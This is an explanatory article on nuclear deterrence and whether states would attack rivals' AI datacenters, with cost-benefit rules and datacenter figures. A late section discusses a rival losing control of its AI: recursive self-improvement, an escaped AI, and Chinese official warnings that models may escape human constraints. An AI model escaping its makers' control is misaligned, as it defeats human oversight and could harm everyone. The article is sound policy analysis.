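# Does nuclear deterrence make attacks on AI datacenters irrelevant between nuclear powers?

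## Nuclear deterrence, second strikes and AI datacenters

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. It has governed relations between the great powers since the early Cold War, and the building of very large AI datacenters raises the question of whether it would prevent attacks on them too. Suppose the United States seemed close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, and Chinese leaders expected to be at America's mercy once it arrived. Would China attack the datacenters where American companies were building it, knowing that the United States could destroy Chinese cities? The United States would face the same choice, with the same risk to its own cities, if China were ahead.

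Some analysts think AI datacenters are irrelevant between nuclear powers, because a state that can retaliate against any nuclear attack has little to fear from a rival's computers and much to fear from a war that starts with missile strikes on the rival's territory. Others reply that advanced AI might find and destroy the weapons a state would use to retaliate, and that a state expecting this has a strong reason to act early. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he thinks even a large lead in AI will not let one nuclear power dominate another while nuclear deterrence lasts, but that it might if AI erodes deterrence.

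### Deterrence, first strikes and second strikes

A state can deter an attack by threatening to make the attacker suffer (deterrence by punishment) or by making the attack unlikely to succeed (deterrence by denial). In *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, Nakao (2019) explains the difference in terms of guns and butter, with denial disrupting the aggressor's military forces and punishment damaging what its civilians value. For a datacenter, denial would mean air defences, or spreading chips over so many sites that destroying a few would achieve little. Punishment would mean threatening to hit the attacker's own datacenters or its cities.

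Nuclear deterrence relies almost entirely on the threat of punishment, because no country can stop a large missile attack. Its strength therefore depends on credibility, which is how far the other side believes that a state would carry out its threat. Few people doubt that a government would use nuclear weapons after losing its cities, but it is far less clear whether it would do so after losing a datacenter.

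A first strike is an opening nuclear attack. An attack on cities would leave the victim's missiles intact for retaliation, so an attacker who hoped to survive would target the victim's missiles, bombers and submarines instead. Strategists call this counterforce. Its most extreme form is a disarming first strike, which aims to destroy every weapon the other side could use to retaliate. Damage limitation aims to destroy enough of them to make the retaliation less terrible. A country has a second-strike capability if it can survive a first strike and still retaliate with a devastating nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that a first strike would be suicidal when both sides have this capability.

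Nuclear deterrence depends on the force that would be left after an enemy's attack. In the 1950s many Americans judged it by comparing arsenals, which Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, thought was a mistake. His 1958 RAND paper, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, points out that one outdated bomb from one obsolete bomber might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground.

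UMBC's *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* expresses the same idea in symbols. Let D1 be the damage that the United States could do to the Soviet Union's cities by striking first, and D2 the damage it could still do after absorbing a Soviet strike on its forces. The difference, D1 − D2, is the Soviet Union's penalty for waiting, the extra damage it would suffer by letting the Americans strike first. If d1 and d2 are the corresponding figures for Soviet strikes on the United States, then d1 − d2 is the American penalty, and the instability of the balance is

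(D1 − D2) × (d1 − d2).

If each side could destroy 100 cities by striking first but only 10 by striking second, the difference is 90 for each. The product of the two differences is 90 × 90, or 8,100, and both sides have reason to shoot early and to fear that the other will. If the same number of warheads were kept somewhere safer, so that each side could destroy 90 cities even after an attack, the product would fall to 10 × 10, or 100.

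A world can count as stable by this measure even if one side is helpless. During the early American nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union had no bombs, so d1 and d2 were both zero, and so was their product. The product would also be zero if a state used AI to disarm its rival completely.

A country's total arsenal can be much larger than the part an attacker must expect to survive a first strike, as Britain's shows. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimate that Britain has 225 warheads, about 40 of them on the one submarine at sea at any given time. A surprise attacker could hope to destroy the rest in port or in storage, but would have to plan for retaliation with those 40.

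The United States spreads its nuclear weapons over three kinds of launcher, known as the triad. Kristensen and Korda count 400 land-based missiles, 14 missile submarines and 65 nuclear-capable bombers as of January 2026. The land-based missiles sit in hardened silos at known locations, but an enemy would have to hit each silo separately. Since each of these missiles now carries a single warhead, the enemy would use at least one warhead for every one it destroyed. Bombers are easy targets on the runway but can take off on warning.

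Submarines at sea are the safest of all, because radar hardly works through seawater and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. The ten to twelve American boats that carry missiles at any one time have about 970 warheads aboard, or 80 to 100 each, so a single surviving boat could ruin a country. The first Minuteman missiles in silos and Polaris missiles on submarines arrived from 1960 onward and, according to The Defense Post (2024), quickly ended the vulnerability that had worried Wohlstetter.

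Russia and China have silos, submarines and bombers too, but both also carry missiles on large trucks that move around and hide under netting or in tunnels. Unlike silos, which rely on their hardening and large numbers to survive an attack, the trucks rely on the enemy not knowing where they are. Winter-Levy says that the United States never adopted truck-mounted missiles because its public would not accept nuclear weapons on the highways. The trucks are protected only as long as the enemy cannot track them. That protection matters more to China, which has about 620 warheads to America's 3,700, than to a state that could lose most of its force and still retaliate.

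### Preventive and preemptive attack

An attack is preemptive if the attacker believes that the enemy is about to strike, or has begun to, and wants to strike first. It is preventive if the attacker expects no strike for now but fears what the enemy will be able to do later. The quantity D1 − D2 measures the temptation to preempt, since it is what a state loses by waiting through one crisis. A preventive attacker instead compares its position today with the one it expects to have in several years. China, for example, could have an adequate second strike now and still worry that AI will eliminate that capability by the end of the decade.

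Almost any attack on a datacenter would be preventive. Training a model may take months, and outsiders can only guess what the finished model will be able to do. Worried leaders have time to bargain, spy, copy the work or hide more of their missiles, which they could not do with warheads already in the air. A preventive attack would also be harder to justify to other governments.

If Chinese leaders believed that a finished American AI system would help disarm them within days, they would see the datacenter as part of the American nuclear forces and an attack on it as preemptive. The Americans, who might have no such plan, would see an unprovoked attack on a civilian building.

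### What an AI datacenter is

The research group Epoch AI defines an AI datacenter as a group of neighbouring buildings, usually within 10 kilometres of each other, that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. It estimates the size of these sites from satellite images and permits. Companies use them to train models, run experiments, and run finished models for customers. The chips sit in racks a little over two metres tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a common rack from the chip designer Nvidia holds 72 processors and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary datacenter.

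AI datacenters produce too much heat for air alone to remove. Operators run liquid through the racks and release the heat outdoors through rows of large chillers, which are easy to recognise from space. Thousands of workers from many firms help build each site. For these reasons, Epoch AI thinks nobody could keep such a site secret for long, and it doubts the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

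The largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the AI developers Anthropic and Cursor also use it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts it at 946 megawatts in June 2026, with at least 440,000 Nvidia processors and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. SpaceXAI has since expanded it, and Epoch AI now puts it at 1,246 megawatts.

These figures show how much power the computing hardware could use. Sites typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, so the actual draw would be 750 to 1,000 megawatts, about as much as the city of San Diego uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about one in five such estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

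Companies gather so many chips in one place because of how they train models. Each chip processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, should change. The chips must then pool their results before continuing. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they do this several times a second, and every extra cable and connection adds delay.

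But distance is less of an obstacle than this suggests. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a plan for a 10-gigawatt training run, several times the size of any present site, spread across 23 American locations along 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The chips would take about five seconds to process each batch, and pooling the results between sites would take less than a quarter of a second. Pooling would therefore add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1 percent of the cost of building the datacenters.

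Companies still prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for it, because each long link adds a possible point of failure and each site needs its own permits. Google has a newer method for training across scattered sites, Decoupled DiLoCo, but according to the newsletter Data Center Richness, it will supplement the giant sites rather than replace them. Companies thus concentrate their computing largely for convenience. A government that seriously expected missile attacks could push them to spread out, and the engineering problems and delays would be a bigger obstacle than the expense of fibre.

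A rival currently knows where to attack. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory have modelled AI as an instrument of national power, and Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* lists chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff as the resources in their model that a rival could try to degrade. Bombing is only one way to do this, and Iran bombed Amazon's datacenters in the Gulf in March 2026.

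A state that lost Colossus 2 would lose tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips and whatever training was in progress. Customers of three AI companies might lose service the same day. Rebuilding would normally take about two years, although Musk's engineers reportedly built the first Colossus in 122 days. The researchers, their methods and any copies of models stored elsewhere would survive.

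Most of the country's compute, meaning its AI chips and the datacenters that house them, would also survive a single strike. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks total 15.7 gigawatts of capacity. Colossus 2 accounts for 8 percent of that, and the five largest sites together account for 28 percent. These shares overstate the loss, because the tracked sites hold only part of the world's AI chips. One successful strike would be a disaster for the company that was hit and a setback for the United States. An attacker would have to hit many sites to stop American AI development, and an attack on that scale starts to look like a general war.

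### Which nuclear powers have frontier AI

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States and Russia hold almost 86 percent of the world's 12,187 warheads. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, is also concentrated in two countries, the United States and China.

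Almost all the datacenters on a list of large sites that Epoch AI published in June 2026 are American-owned. One is in China, and none are in the other seven nuclear-armed states. The list is incomplete, and a country can do good AI research without a giant datacenter or by using one abroad. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, but the sites listed under its name are in Nebraska, Iowa, Texas and other American states.

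Electricity accounts for some of the gap. American AI datacenters may need as much as 30 gigawatts by late 2027. By Epoch AI's comparison, that would be 5 percent of average power generation in the United States and 2.5 percent in China, but half in France and about 90 percent in Britain. France and Britain are also American allies, with little reason to fear an attack by the United States or to plan one against it.

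China is close to the United States in the quality of its models but well behind in computing hardware. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China level with the G7 democracies and their partners in AI models, but judges those countries dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's datacenter in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power and the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Colossus 2 had the capacity of 1.1 million H100s at its June size. The Huawei site has about two-fifths as much computing capacity per megawatt as Colossus 2.

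If the United States and China destroyed each other's largest datacenters one for one, the United States would lose far more compute in each exchange. China is also more likely to fear being left behind. For both reasons, a Chinese attack is the more natural one to worry about, though an American government that saw its lead disappearing could reason the same way.

Russia has about 4,400 usable warheads, more than any other state, but no known datacenter in this class. It could feel as threatened as China by an American superintelligence, or threatened by a Chinese one. If it attacked a datacenter, the victim would have no comparable Russian site to hit in return, so a threat to retaliate in kind would do little to deter it. The debate nevertheless centres on the United States and China, because only they have both the arsenals to deter each other and frontier datacenters that the other might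 want to destroy.

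## Two arguments that attacks on datacenters do not matter

The claim that attacks on datacenters are irrelevant between nuclear powers rests on two arguments, which analysts often treat as one. The first is that a state with a secure second strike doesn't need to attack datacenters. The second is that it can't risk attacking them, because it might start a nuclear war. The second argument could hold even if the first fails, since China might have an excellent reason to bomb an American datacenter and still be too frightened to do it.

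The two arguments also depend on different arsenals. The argument that China doesn't need to attack American datacenters depends on Chinese weapons surviving an American first strike, while the argument that China isn't free to attack them depends on the American weapons that could hit China in return. If an American AI system learned to find China's truck-mounted missiles, China would have a strong reason to attack the datacenters running that system, but it would have as much to fear from American retaliation as before.

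### No need

The argument from no need has four premises:

1. Nobody can conquer a state with a secure second strike.
2. Nobody can dictate to such a state on matters it considers vital.
3. A rival's AI, however good, will not take the second strike away.
4. Only conquest or dictation would be bad enough to justify attacking a nuclear power.

If all four are true, a state with a secure second strike has no vital reason to attack a rival's datacenters.

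The political scientist James Fearon defends the first three in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). His example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now the United States cannot safely invade it and has not managed to make it give up its weapons programme. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

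Premise 2 relies on his account of how nuclear powers settle disputes. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more. Winter-Levy and Lalwani discussed with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours how American leverage over Russia is limited because, on issues that matter enough to them, the Russians can always threaten to make a nuclear war or accident more likely.

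Strategists dispute premise 3 the most. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, leave open whether it is true and ask what would follow if it were. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable tasks. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, they argue, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. If the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory, but it would tend to lose proxy wars and could no longer police the globe. They doubt, for example, that it could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

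Premise 4 holds only if such losses are bearable, and a state may not see them that way. If China fell behind, it might lose any hope of controlling Taiwan, which its leaders could well consider vital.

A superintelligent system might also escape its makers' control. Oscar Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that this would be no better for China than American domination. China's nuclear weapons would do little to prevent it, because they can deter the American government from attacking but not from making a mistake.

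### No freedom

The argument from no freedom has three premises:

5. Any attack big enough to slow a nuclear power's AI would carry a serious risk of nuclear war.
6. That risk is worse than anything the attacker would suffer by letting its rival go on.
7. Leaders will judge this correctly.

If these are true, no state would dare to attack.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States was prepared to do in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, if the alternative was a rival with a decisive advantage. That possibility undercuts premise 6. They consider it most likely if the rival's AI was plainly going through an intelligence explosion,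 in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster rate.

Premise 5 is plausible for a missile attack on a dozen sites but much less plausible for a computer virus. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst whose chapter follows Fearon's, is certain that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, although nobody can be sure beforehand where the limit lies. A defender of the premise would have to show that attacks below that limit are too weak to slow the victim's AI.

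Leaders can misjudge the risks in either direction. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack. But leaders who wrongly believed that a rival was about to disarm them might attack when they had no need to.

Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months. Multiplying the two gives a 42 percent chance that China expects this loss and carries out the sabotage, despite both arguments. These are one analyst's rough guesses. The sabotage could be anything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, though Delaney thinks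 the more violent methods are far less likely.

### What "irrelevant" could mean

The claim that attacks on datacenters are strategically irrelevant between nuclear powers comes in three strengths.

The weakest version is that nuclear powers will never attempt such an attack. This forecast could come true through habit, ignorance or luck, and the threat of attack could still matter a great deal. Nuclear powers have never fired nuclear weapons at each other, yet they have spent decades and vast sums planning for it. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* describes developing ways to disrupt a rival's technology as part of a cyber command's ordinary work, so some preparation for attacks on datacenters is probably routine already.

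A stronger version of the argument is that an attack would always do the attacker more harm than good. Leaders might still order one by mistake.

The strongest version of the claim that attacks do not matter is that an attack could never change the outcome of the rivalry, even if it succeeded and nobody retaliated. The argument from no freedom does not support this version, because fear of retaliation has no bearing on what a successful attack would achieve. The argument from no need gives it some support, because if a lead in AI cannot decide the rivalry, neither can the loss of one. But that argument covers only whether one country could conquer the other or dictate to it. A large enough attack might still affect which country ended up richer or had more influence abroad.

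### When an attack pays

A simple rule shows what would make an attack worth attempting. An attack pays if

d × L > q × N + C.

L is the loss that the attacker expects if its rival succeeds in AI, and d is the share of that loss that an attack would avert. q is the chance of nuclear war that the attack adds, N is the loss from such a war, and C is every other loss from the attack, such as reduced trade or damage from retaliation against the attacker's own datacenters. People who make the argument from no need think that L is small, while those who make the argument from no freedom think that q × N is large.

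The numbers in this example are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose nuclear war is a loss of 100, an attack adds a 5 percent chance of it, and the attack's other losses total 2. Suppose also that the attack averts 30 percent of the loss from the rival's success. The attack itself then causes an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 + 2, or 7.

| Loss from rival's success (L) | Gain from attack (d × L) | Cost of attack | Does it pay? | Added chance of nuclear war at which it stops paying |
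|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 | No | 1 percent |
| 30 | 9 | 7 | Yes | 7 percent |
| 90 | 27 | 7 | Yes | 25 percent |

The attack becomes worthwhile when L passes about 23, which means the rival's success would need to be only about a quarter as bad as a nuclear war. The answer changes if nuclear war is much worse than every other outcome. If N were 1,000, the harm from attacking would be 52, and the attack would not be worthwhile even with L at 90. But leaders who expected to lose their country, or their lives, in either case might see little difference between L and N.

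*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar formula for a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D the cost of nuclear war and I the cost of acting. The strike pays only if success is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is 2, a state with an even chance of success would need a prize worth more than 104. With a one-in-ten chance, the prize would have to be worth more than 920. A secure second strike brings π, the chance of success, close to zero, and then no realistic prize is large enough.

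Unlike a successful first strike, a successful attack on a datacenter would not remove the danger of nuclear retaliation, because the victim would still have all its nuclear weapons. The rule for datacenters therefore has separate terms for how well the attack works and how likely it is to start a nuclear war.

RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines the same choice without a formula. According to the newsletter Import AI, it considers how the balance of power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Across three scenarios, it finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

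Under the rule, one possible explanation is that a state with a monopoly might expect its AI to blunt a rival's retaliation. If that cut N from 100 to 20, the expected loss from attacking would fall from 7 to 3, and an attack would break even at an L of only 10. So the leading state may be the one to worry about, at least once its lead is large.

### What the rule leaves out

Because q is only the chance of nuclear war that an attack adds, the rule does not show the chance of war if nobody attacks. Suppose leaders put the chance of nuclear war at 20 percent if they do nothing and 25 percent if they attack. Then q is 5 percent, as in the example. If they instead put it at 30 percent if they do nothing and still 25 percent if they attack, q is minus 5 percent, and attacking looks safer even if they care little about AI. The risk of war is therefore unlikely to deter leaders who think war is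 inevitable.

The rule also compares an attack only with doing nothing, but a state that is falling behind could instead steal its rival's models. Peter Wildeford writes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it could probably also harden its nuclear systems enough to keep a credible second strike. Mueller thinks China might even be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. An attack could destroy the work that China hoped to copy.

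Finally, the rule treats a 5 percent chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 5, but real leaders may not. Some would refuse any serious risk of losing their cities, whatever they stood to gain, and others might take extreme risks once they thought they were doomed. All of them would have to guess L and q, which nobody has measured.

### How the two arguments weaken each other

L and q both depend on how much AI matters. If compute is not vital, China has little reason to attack it, but it is also hard to believe that an American president would risk American cities over a datacenter. The more vital compute is, the easier the nuclear threat is to believe, and the stronger China's motive to attack. Claiming that superintelligence could not threaten a nuclear power therefore makes it harder to argue that a nuclear power would go to war to protect its datacenters.

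To deter an attack, the added chance of nuclear war must be at least (d × L − C) / N. With the invented numbers, this minimum rises by 3 percentage points for every 10 points of L, from 1 percent when little is at stake (L = 10) to 25 percent when L is 90. A government may struggle to convince anyone that it would run such a high risk for the sake of its AI industry.

The same difficulty faces a government that wants to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that might persuade the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race raises the risk of a great-power war. These assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. A Chinese government that shared them would have good reason to try to stop the Americans.

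The two arguments are still compatible. Mueller notes that nuclear weapons are so destructive that leaders are likely to take even a small chance of their use seriously. The United States would only have to convince China that it might retaliate. It might also retaliate because China had killed Americans on American soil, even if the chips were worth little. Goldstein and Salib expect nuclear threats to remain credible against an invasion of the United States, though a strike on one campus in Tennessee falls far short of an invasion.

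The arguments are weaker if AI is vital to only one side. China might expect to lose its independence if the United States succeeded, while the United States expected to lose only a commercial and military lead if China stopped it. In Fearon's auction, China would then be willing to bid higher, even though the United States has about six times as many warheads.

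## Does a secure second strike protect a state that falls behind in AI?

If AI never became good enough to disarm a nuclear power, a state that lost the AI race would keep its second strike, and no rival could safely invade it. It could still lose allies, markets, distant wars and perhaps, in time, its system of government. These losses would justify attacking the winner's datacenters only if nuclear weapons could not prevent them and they outweighed the risks of attacking.

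### What nuclear weapons protect

Goldstein and Salib grant that AGI would give a country enormous military power. The country could put the equivalent of tens of millions of brilliant scientists to work on hypersonic missiles, fly millions of combat drones with the skill of a great fighter pilot, and overwhelm a rival's cyber defences. It would probably win any conventional war, and it might want to start one before its rivals built AGI too.

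If one state won the AI race, its better drones would not protect its cities from nuclear retaliation, so the loser would still be safe from conquest. But the threat of nuclear retaliation is much less effective at deterring attacks on other countries. The United States could not credibly threaten Russia with a nuclear strike for invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not endanger America's existence and Russia could have struck back. Goldstein and Salib think nuclear powers have settled into a convention of neither using nor threatening nuclear weapons in proxy wars, which the side with the stronger conventional forces can usually expect to win. A country with AGI could therefore start proxy wars with impunity. Goldstein and Salib expect more wars as a result, but not necessarily a much higher risk of all-out nuclear war, provided that the winner does not invade states with working arsenals.

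The convention is looser than this suggests, since Russia has repeatedly hinted at using nuclear weapons to limit Western help for Ukraine. Superior technology also doesn't reliably win wars. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States had an unquestionable technological advantage in Vietnam and against the Taliban, but lost both wars. A state that loses an AI race might do better in proxy wars than Goldstein and Salib expect.

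Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear weapons limit how far a stronger state can coerce a rival, and that it reaches this limit when it threatens the rival's territory or the survival of its government. The limit protects Russia even though the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic weight of North Korea, yet they have had little success making it do anything it strongly opposes. Sanctions, information campaigns and cyberattacks all have a poor record against nuclear powers. Winter-Levy therefore doubts that a state with superintelligence could get around a rival's nuclear weapons simply by using economic or digital pressure.

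These examples show that a poor nuclear power can survive alongside a much richer rival, but it may achieve little more than survival. North Korea also depends on China for oil and food, which gives the Chinese government influence over it despite its warheads. Chinese leaders would hardly find a position like North Korea's tolerable if China lost the AI race. AI might also provide forms of pressure that work better than those the United States has tried so far.

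### Subnuclear dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two advantages that AI might give a state. A strategic monopoly is a lead so large that it cancels rivals' nuclear deterrents and leaves them at the leading state's mercy. Subnuclear dominance leaves rivals' deterrents intact but gives the state superiority in every contest short of nuclear war. It might come from advanced drones, electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, or a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure.

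If second-strike forces remain secure, subnuclear dominance is the most a state can achieve, and it would be hard to use against a nuclear power's homeland. A government whose electricity, water and banks failed on the same day might conclude that its enemy was trying to destroy the country, and other states would take its nuclear threats seriously. The dominant state could use that dominance more safely at sea or in countries without nuclear weapons.

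If China fell behind in AI, its main loss would probably be any hope of controlling Taiwan. Its leaders may think Taiwan is worth some risk of nuclear war. But if so, they could wait and threaten nuclear war when the United States moved to make the island's separation permanent, which it might never do, instead of bombing datacenters years earlier. If they waited, though, China would face much stronger American forces and might have to choose between giving in and using nuclear weapons first, whereas an early attack on datacenters could be conventional. The prospect of losing Taiwan would therefore give China a motive to attack datacenters, but probably not a sufficient one unless its leaders thought their government could not survive the loss.

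The United States would have more to lose than China from a rival's dominance below the nuclear level. It has promised to defend dozens of countries, most of which have no nuclear weapons, while China has few such commitments. If the United States fell behind in AI, its alliances might dissolve without any attack on American soil. That would greatly reduce American power but leave the country itself safe, whereas bombing Chinese datacenters would put American cities at risk.

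Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, because a rival in control of a much more powerful system would threaten their survival. This follows if the system could bring a strategic monopoly, but not if it could bring only subnuclear dominance. Their precedents for preventive action are the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did not attack in either case, even though neither target had a secure second strike.

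### Demands too small to fight over

A dominant state could also take what it wanted in small steps. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an internet forum, describes how the United States might do this over Taiwan. It would gradually build an overwhelming conventional advantage while using sophisticated propaganda to persuade the Chinese elite that a war would end in humiliating defeat. Meanwhile, automated attacks, each too small to trace with confidence, would slow China's industry and military research and widen the American lead.

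A series of small demands is hard to deter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state would risk nuclear war only to prevent a loss of 10 or more, on a scale where nuclear war is a loss of 100. Its rival makes ten demands, each of which would mean a loss of 4 for the state. The state gives in each time because no single demand is worth risking nuclear war over, and it ends up losing 40.

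The demands are dangerous for the stronger side too. As the forum essay points out, nobody can predict when a demand will stop seeming minor, because that depends on domestic politics, leaders' fears for their regime and even their sense of honour. A leader might tolerate a lot and then react violently to a small provocation. If each demand carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear war, ten of them would carry a combined chance of about 18 percent. An AI system that could predict or manipulate the other side's leaders might lower this risk, though those leaders would probably have their own AI advisers to warn them.

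No single demand would justify an attack on a nuclear power. The whole series might, if leaders could foresee it, but at the start they would have little evidence that more demands would follow. China could also respond on the same scale by damaging one training run at a time. An American president would find it as hard to threaten nuclear war over that as Chinese leaders would over a single American demand.

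### Economic eclipse

The richer state may not need to demand anything. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI chips to become the main source of economic power, because AI agents turn capital into labour. A country's output would then depend less on the size of its population, and China would lose one of its traditional strengths. Datacenters would also become more valuable targets, since an attack on them would destroy production as well as research.

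A second-strike capability did not save the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991 with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. The forum essay attributes the collapse partly to a costly arms race against a much richer opponent. But the planned economy was failing anyway, and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and nationalism in the Soviet republics also did much to cause the collapse. Economic pressure from a rival can weaken a nuclear power, but the Soviet case doesn't show that such pressure alone can destroy one.

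Soviet leaders did not attack the United States to escape this fate. Their decline was gradual, so no particular year looked like the last chance to act, and a war would not have helped their economy. An AI-driven decline could be faster. If two economies started out equal and one grew by 30 percent a year while the other grew by 3 percent, after about twelve years the gap between them would be as wide as the one between the United States and Russia. Even at that pace, the slower country would have time to copy its rival's methods, buy or build chips, and change its policies.

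These remedies would be easier for China than for Russia. According to the forum essay, Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI, and its economy and conventional forces could become obsolete unless another country, such as China, supplied it with chips and models. Smaller nuclear powers could end up as vassals of the leading states. Russia would therefore have a stronger economic motive than China to attack, but bombing one rival's datacenters would not give it an AI industry, and it would still be behind the other rival.

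Relative decline alone would not justify the risk of nuclear war, but leaders might think it did if they expected decline to end in the fall of their regime. Some Americans have encouraged that expectation. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and imagines this leading to an "eternal 1991". People in Moscow and Beijing associate 1991 with the fall of the Soviet Union, a communist superpower.

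### A rival that loses control of its AI

The dangers described so far all come from a rival's success. A rival could also lose control of an AI system, which might then harm every country. Hendrycks and colleagues think this danger is greatest during an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take one year. They think a state running such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

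Nuclear weapons cannot deter an accident, and an escaped AI might have no cities to threaten. China could instead threaten to punish American leaders if their AI project caused an accident, but those leaders would already be risking their own country by running it. If they went ahead because they thought an accident unlikely, they would also think the punishment unlikely.

Competition could make officials more reckless. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that they might accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. They contrast this with the limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton during the Manhattan Project. When scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

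Whether an attack is worthwhile depends heavily on the probability of losing control of an AI. Under the earlier rule, with the same invented numbers, an attack is worthwhile once the expected loss from leaving the rival alone exceeds about 23, on a scale where nuclear war is a loss of 100. If an escaped AI would be as bad as nuclear war, a state would have to put the chance of an escape above about 23 percent to justify an attack. If it would be ten times as bad, because it might kill everyone, a chance above about 2.3 percent would be enough.

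Those thresholds apply only if the attack removes 30 percent of the danger. An attack on American datacenters might remove much less if Chinese companies carried on with similar work. If it removed only 3 percent, it would never be worthwhile in the first case, and in the second it would be worthwhile only if the chance of an escape were above 23 percent. A Chinese government that feared losing control of AI would have to restrain its own companies before attacking American datacenters made sense.

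Of the four dangers, a rival's loss of control over its AI could be the strongest reason to attack a nuclear power, because the harm could be total and a second strike offers no protection against it. The two sides' interests are also closest on this danger. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. China could therefore seek an agreement to slow AI development, which would be safer than an attack and would also cover China's own projects.

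### What Chinese leaders appear to believe

Whether any of these losses leads to an attack depends on what leaders expect. Delaney forecasts a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power, but Chinese officials' public statements mostly concern other dangers.

Loss of control is prominent among them. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces the official warnings to an AI safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The framework did not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. An expanded version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said AI should always remain under human control.

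The strongest warning came on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, Qiushi repeated the warning in a shorter version on its website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

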